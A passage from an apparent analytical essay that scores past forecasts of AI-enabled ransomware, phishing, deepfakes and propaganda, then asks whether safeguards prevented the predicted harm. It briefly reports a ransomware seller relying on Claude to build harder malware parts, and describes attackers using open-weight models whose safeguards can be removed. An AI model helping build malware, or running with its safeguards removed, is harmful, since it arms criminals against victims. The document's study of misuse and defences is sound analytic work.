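| AI contributes to the ransomware threat | 65% | Some gangs used AI: 0.1225 | Ransom payments must rise: 0.4225 |
| Only already capable attackers get help with malware, exploits and moving through networks | 85% | A rare exception doesn't matter: 0.0225 | One exception refutes it: 0.7225 |
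| Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | None known: 0.09 | None known: 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.53 |

On the same evidence, the NCSC did either far better or far worse than someone who answered 50 per cent to everything, depending almost entirely on who decides what counts as correct. The NCSC would presumably choose the generous reading of the first judgement, since its 2024 annual review already reported that criminals were using AI to increase attacks.

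I would read the judgements literally. The first gives no minimum size, so any increase should count. The second requires only a contribution, and AI made one. But the third uses the word "restricted", and Anthropic found a ransomware seller who seemed unable to build the harder parts without Claude, which counts against it. These readings give an average penalty of 0.23, only slightly better than the benchmark, and about three quarters of the total comes from the third judgement.

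Four forecasts are too few to show whether the NCSC's probabilities are generally reliable, especially since one development, such as better agents, could affect several at once. They are more useful for showing why forecasts need precise wording. If the NCSC had specified in advance which count of attacks had to rise, and by how much, the results would be much easier to judge.

### How forecasting sites did

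Forecasting sites usually write such rules before anyone makes a prediction. Metaculus users gave a 75 per cent chance of "yes" on *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt* (2022), a question about whether a harmful deepfake would become front-page news at a major outlet that year. It happened, which earned them a good Brier score of 0.06, but the test was easy to pass because one case anywhere in the world was enough.

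Two questions used Meta's reports on covert campaigns as evidence. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* concerned the possible use of an LLM in an influence operation. The final forecast was 16 per cent, and no report indicated such use, so the score was 0.03. Forecasters did worse on Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), which concerned the 2024 presidential election. They gave it 66 per cent and it resolved No, for a score of 0.44. Both questions depended on what Meta could see and chose to publish, so a No is weak evidence that propagandists weren't using language models.

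The most relevant question about hacking was Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which Manifold copied. It would resolve Yes if, before 2025, an attack that used an LLM in some important way killed someone, caused at least $10 million in damage, or stopped a hospital, a government facility or a company worth $100 million from carrying out its basic functions. The question resolved No, and the crowd's final probability was 0.4 per cent.

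A final forecast is a poor measure of foresight, because by the last weeks of 2024 everyone could see that almost no time was left for the predicted events to happen. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), a Metaculus question about whether a politician in a G20 country would blame such a loss on a deepfake before 2025, had a final forecast of 1 per cent, and the answer was No. But the crowd reached 1 per cent late, and its score over the whole life of the question was −51.7, which is worse than the zero it would have earned by forecasting 50 per cent throughout.

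Even detailed resolution rules leave room for argument. The Hangzhou ransomware attack of November 2023 fulfilled the prediction in BlackBerry's survey but did not produce a Yes on Metaculus. A Manifold user asked whether mass phishing written by an LLM would count, and got no answer on the page. Another Manifold question, about cloned voices in the 2024 presidential race, resolved No despite the fake Biden call because the rules required one party to use the fake against its opponent.

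The longest dispute concerned Manifold's *Will we find out in 2023 about a nation state using LLMs* to write propaganda. The user who judged the question believed many states had already done so, but resolved it No because no public evidence tied both a state and a language model to a particular message. Some traders objected that the requirement that propaganda be deceptive appeared only in a comment, not in the question itself. The ruling fitted the words "find out", but it would have been a mistake to treat it as evidence that states were not using the technology. OpenAI exposed several such operations in May 2024.

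Experienced forecasters seem to expect slower change than subject experts. Frick (2023), in *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials*, compared the two groups on six questions about AI and disinformation. INFER was the earlier name of RAND's forecasting site, and the experts were attending a seminar for American officials and policy specialists. The INFER forecasters gave lower odds than the experts on every question, whether it concerned a new threat or a new defence. For example, they put the chance of further bans on AI models at 36 per cent, while the experts put it at 54 per cent.

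Frick suggests that the forecasters kept in mind that major changes are rare. Expecting little change is a good rule for short deadlines, and it would have given the right answer to most questions about dramatic developments in 2023 and 2024. But a forecaster who always follows it will have an excellent record only until a major change happens, and would have been badly surprised by the attacks of autumn 2026.

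### What the better forecasts did

The NCSC's table of attackers and activities was one of the best features of any early forecast. It treated phishing separately from movement inside a network, instead of making a single statement about "the cyber threat", so we can see that the agency was largely right about the first and wrong about the second.

*Hacking with AI* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, also rated AI's help separately for each phase of an attack. In February 2024, DFRLab found no evidence that AI could connect the phases without a person, but gave reasons to keep watching for this. That was good advice, because such a development would make the ratings out of date.

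Setting a limited horizon also helped. The British government ended its October 2023 forecast at 2025 because AI was changing quickly and researchers disagreed on how to measure it. Its judgement that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking was right for that period, and the forecast didn't cover 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues show the value of stating assumptions. In February 2024 they judged that open-weight models added little risk when attackers used them to search for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools, and that improved models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By autumn 2026 attackers were using cheap open models in many break-ins. These attackers mostly exploited known weaknesses, so the break-ins don't directly refute the 2024 judgement about finding flaws, but they are a good reason to check whether its assumptions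 still hold. The researchers also acknowledge that their framework can assess only dangers that someone has already thought of.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

People whose warnings did not come true have a reasonable defence. A warning may persuade companies and governments to act, and if their action prevents the harm, the prediction will look wrong even though the warning was useful.

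There is some evidence for each step. California passed a law against election deepfakes in response to the fears, and PetaPixel reports that OpenAI blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of candidates in the month before the presidential election. Meta credited its own rules for the small share of AI content in the misinformation that fact-checkers found. Hughes and colleagues found that chatbots' safeguards frustrated beginners on criminal forums.

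None of this shows how much harm the safeguards prevented. Many of the people whose requests OpenAI refused may have wanted a joke, and others could have used a different image generator. Meta said that its "existing policies and processes proved sufficient", according to The Washington Times (2024), but it benefits from saying that its policies worked. Some of those policies may date from after the warnings, but Meta had been removing networks of fake accounts for years before ChatGPT, so the warnings didn't prompt all of its work.

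The defence is also much more convincing for some failed predictions than for others. If criminals hardly used a tool, safeguards may be the reason. But spammers and propagandists did use language models on a large scale, and the models produced what they asked for. Where the predicted effects still didn't appear, limits on the models can't be the main explanation. Spam filters, banks and social media platforms may have contained the damage, although most of those protections existed before chatbots became a concern.

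Forecasters can account for defensive measures in advance, so that they can't later use them to excuse a missed prediction. The NCSC stated in January 2024 that better AI defences would offset some of AI's effect on attacks, so its probabilities already allowed for a response. A forecaster who means "this will happen unless companies act" should say so and name the action.

OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 provides a rough early test. If withholding the larger versions had been preventing a wave of fake news, some misuse should have appeared as OpenAI released them. Kapoor and colleagues report that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during this period. This suggests that the danger was small to begin with, although the period was short and GPT-2 was hard for ordinary people to use.

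A better test would compare similar groups with and without a safeguard. A company could introduce a new restriction in some countries a few months before others, and researchers could see whether misuse falls only where the restriction applies. They would also have to check whether blocked users moved to another model. Musser's calculations suggest that many propagandists would, because monitoring one company's model does little to raise their costs when they can download a free alternative.

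Open-weight models allow another comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. If safeguards had been preventing much of the predicted harm, misuse should rise when open models become capable enough for the same task. The attacks of autumn 2026 partly fit this pattern, since many attackers used cheap open models, but free hacking frameworks became available at about the same time. Researchers would need to compare attacks that used the same framework with open and with restricted models to separate the two causes.
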